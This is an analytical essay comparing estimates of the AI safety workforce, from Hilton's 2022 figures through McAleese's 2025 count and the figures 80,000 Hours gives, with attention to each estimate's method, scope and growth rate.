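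In July 2025, 80,000 Hours published *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a new profile by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi. Qureshi told forum readers that it replaced the 2022 article. The profile cites a 2022 estimate by 80,000 Hours that "about 300 people" were working on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, but Hilton had raised that figure to 400 before the end of the year. Using the older figure exaggerates the field's growth, because the 2025 total of 1,100 that the profile cites is 3.7 times 300 but only 2.75 times 400.

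Old links to Hilton's profile now lead to a different estimate, which *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, a personal web page, quotes as "a few thousand people". Anyone who follows a citation from 2022 or 2023 to check the 300 or the 400 will find a number several times as high, for a differently defined group.

### McAleese's count for 2025

The figure of 1,100 FTE comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a new count that McAleese published on 27 September 2025. He first counted 620 FTE at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. He later revised these figures to 604 FTE at 67 technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones. Both totals round to 1,100.

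McAleese found the organisations through Google searches, the AI research tool Gemini Deep Research, and data from Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS. He then looked at each group's website, LinkedIn page and published work. He called the final figure for each "an intuitive guess". The largest entries were the UK AI Security Institute (50 technical and 25 governance staff), the European AI Office (50), and Anthropic and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40 each).

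A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that this counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. It left out academics and others who do such work without using the label. It also included some employees who work on other things, but the researcher expected the omissions to matter more. McAleese agreed, said he was using the count as a proxy for the number of people working on AI safety, and thought he might add an "other" category. The researcher also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. McAleese asked for their names.

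The estimates for the same researcher's centre show how rough the guesses are. McAleese estimated that it had 25 people in 2022 and 10 in 2025, while the researcher put the technical staff at about 18. Most of the apparent fall may therefore be due to a bad guess in one of those years.

Other readers reported both overcounts and undercounts. McAleese had listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTE, and replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. He had estimated Google DeepMind's technical safety staff at 30, but a commenter thought the team had more than 40 people. A reader who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTE were relevant to risks from transformative AI, and expected a similar overcount at other broad institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated some of these.

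A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* tried to estimate the size of the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022, McAleese estimated that the technical field had fewer than 50 people in 2016, but he later raised that figure to more than 100. The commenter argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, the true current number is probably also 50 to 100% higher than his count, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTE.

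I would not put much weight on that inference, because most of the revision for 2016 could be an artefact.

The 2025 tables have ten entries dated 2016 or earlier, totalling 108 FTE. McAleese's new model assumes that each group has had its current size since the year it began, so it counts 15 safety researchers at OpenAI in its first year and 30 at DeepMind in 2010. His old model assumed that each organisation grew gradually. He gave this change as one reason for the higher figures and the longer list of organisations as another.

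### Did the field grow from 400 to 1,100?

Comparing McAleese's two counts is a better test of growth than comparing Hilton's 400 with the new 1,100, because the same person made both of McAleese's counts. But his definition seems to have widened. In 2022 he counted work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI and excluded short-term problems. In 2025 he told a reader that the technical organisations he had covered worked on various risks, including misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend).

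Technical FTE roughly doubled, while non-technical FTE rose more than fivefold. McAleese's tables give each organisation's starting year, which distinguishes the groups that already existed in 2022 from the newer ones. The figures below use his revised technical list and the 45 non-technical organisations in his table.

| | 2022 count | 2025, organisations dating from 2022 or earlier | 2025, newer organisations | 2025 total |
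|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 277 | 361 | 243 | 604 |
| Non-technical | 86 | 294 | 195 | 489 |

McAleese can't have overlooked staff at the newer organisations in 2022, because those organisations didn't exist yet. Some of their staff had moved from older groups, though, and METR, which evaluates AI systems and has 31 FTE in the table, was called ARC Evals until 2023.

The increase at older organisations could come from hiring, wider inclusion or both. It is only 84 FTE in technical work, so wider inclusion probably explains little of the doubling there. In non-technical work it is 208 FTE, about half of the whole rise, and at least some of that comes from a change in whom McAleese counted. He counted 4 people at the Leverhulme Centre in 2022 and 25 in 2025, and a quarter of 25 is about 6. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society all existed by 2018 and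 have a combined 48 FTE in the 2025 table. That is more than half of his non-technical count for 2022, so he probably left most of those people out that year.

If all of the increase at older organisations came from counting more broadly, the field grew from 363 people to about 800, or 2.2 times as many, and if none of it did, the field tripled. The lower figure may be too high, because the European AI Office's 50 FTE might not all meet Hilton's definition of direct work, but the field still doubles without them.

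The comparison is also biased the other way, because McAleese's 2025 table has no equivalent of the "other" row, which held 80 people in 2022. Without those 80, the number of technical staff at listed organisations tripled, from 197 to 604. But some of the 80 have presumably joined these organisations since, which would look like growth even though nobody had entered the field.

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical data for 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year in FTE and 24% in organisations. Going from 277 to 604 in three years takes about 30% a year. The fitted rate is probably too low for recent years, because assuming that every group started at its current size inflates the early part of the curve. One reader estimated that AI capabilities were growing by 30 to 40% a year. By comparison, the safety field would be falling behind at 21% but might be roughly keeping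 pace at 30%.

For non-technical work, McAleese found that a straight line fitted well, with faster growth from around 2023. He also described this as growth of about 30% a year, but that rate can't hold for the whole period, because linear growth adds the same number of people every year and so falls in percentage terms. The number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" is better evidence of growth. It rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300, although researchers choose their own tags and many people who study AI governance don't work on existential risk.

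### The numbers in use in 2026

McAleese's count seems to be the latest one made organisation by organisation, and forum writers were still linking to it in July 2026. 80,000 Hours also cites it, alongside its own broader estimates. Two of these are in its 2026 career guide, and another is in its article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*.

| Estimate | People | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
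| Hilton, August 2022 | 300 | Direct work on existential risk from AI |
| Hilton, December 2022 | 400 | The same |
| McAleese, September 2025 | 1,100 | Work at AI safety organisations |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 profile | A few thousand | Major AI risks |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 career guide | About 1,000 | Research on AI alignment and control |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 career guide | Tens | Preventing the use of AI to concentrate power |
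| 80,000 Hours, 2026 general article | A few thousand | The most important risks from artificial general intelligence |

Most of the differences come from scope. In both the profile and the general article, 80,000 Hours argues that 1,100 is probably too low because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. It doesn't explain how it gets from 1,100 to a few thousand. Fenwick and Qureshi acknowledge that the larger figure includes people who don't focus on the new profile's subject, the danger of AI systems seeking power, so the number who do must be smaller.

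The career guide's figure of about 1,000 has the opposite problem. It covers people researching alignment (making AI systems act as intended) and control (having safeguards in case they don't). The guide's only source is McAleese's estimate of 1,100, but nearly half of those people do non-technical work, so his figures support a number closer to 600. A thousand could still be right if he missed a lot of researchers, but 80,000 Hours doesn't argue this in the guide. The guide's note for the "tens" of people working on concentration of power cites a book of historical economic statistics, apparently by mistake.

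80,000 Hours argues that a few thousand is still a small number by comparing it with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity that it says has around 3,000 to 4,000 employees. One of its sources gives 3,000 and another 4,459. The general article also cites the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. These are single organisations in very large fields, so the comparison supports the claim that far more people work on the environment or public health. But it counts all of an organisation's staff, while the AI figure counts only people whose work focuses on AI risk. The Nature Conservancy says it employs over 1,000 scientists, which would be a fairer comparison for a count of researchers.

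McAleese, who thought the field needed at least a few thousand people, compared it with large technical projects instead. He listed about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, using estimates he got from ChatGPT with web search. His extreme cases were the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which took one person, Newton. One reader replied that a few thousand might be enough, but that too few would be much worse than too many.

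A much narrower definition gives a much lower number. In *PSA*, a short LessWrong post from June, Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) argued that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. They wrote it after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was doing this. They classed evaluations of what AI systems can do, risk assessments, control and policy as indirect work, and said they weren't claiming that the people doing it had made a mistake.

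A commenter on *PSA* defined direct alignment work differently, as research that would probably still matter as AI improved. The commenter thought this included research on supervising more capable systems, on interpretability and on how models generalise, and guessed that "a few hundred people" did it. That is compatible with McAleese's 600 technical FTE, many of whom work on evaluations or control. Hilton used "directly" far more broadly than the commenter or Nguyen and peterbarnett did, since his 400 included governance and advocacy staff, none of whom would count as doing direct alignment work.
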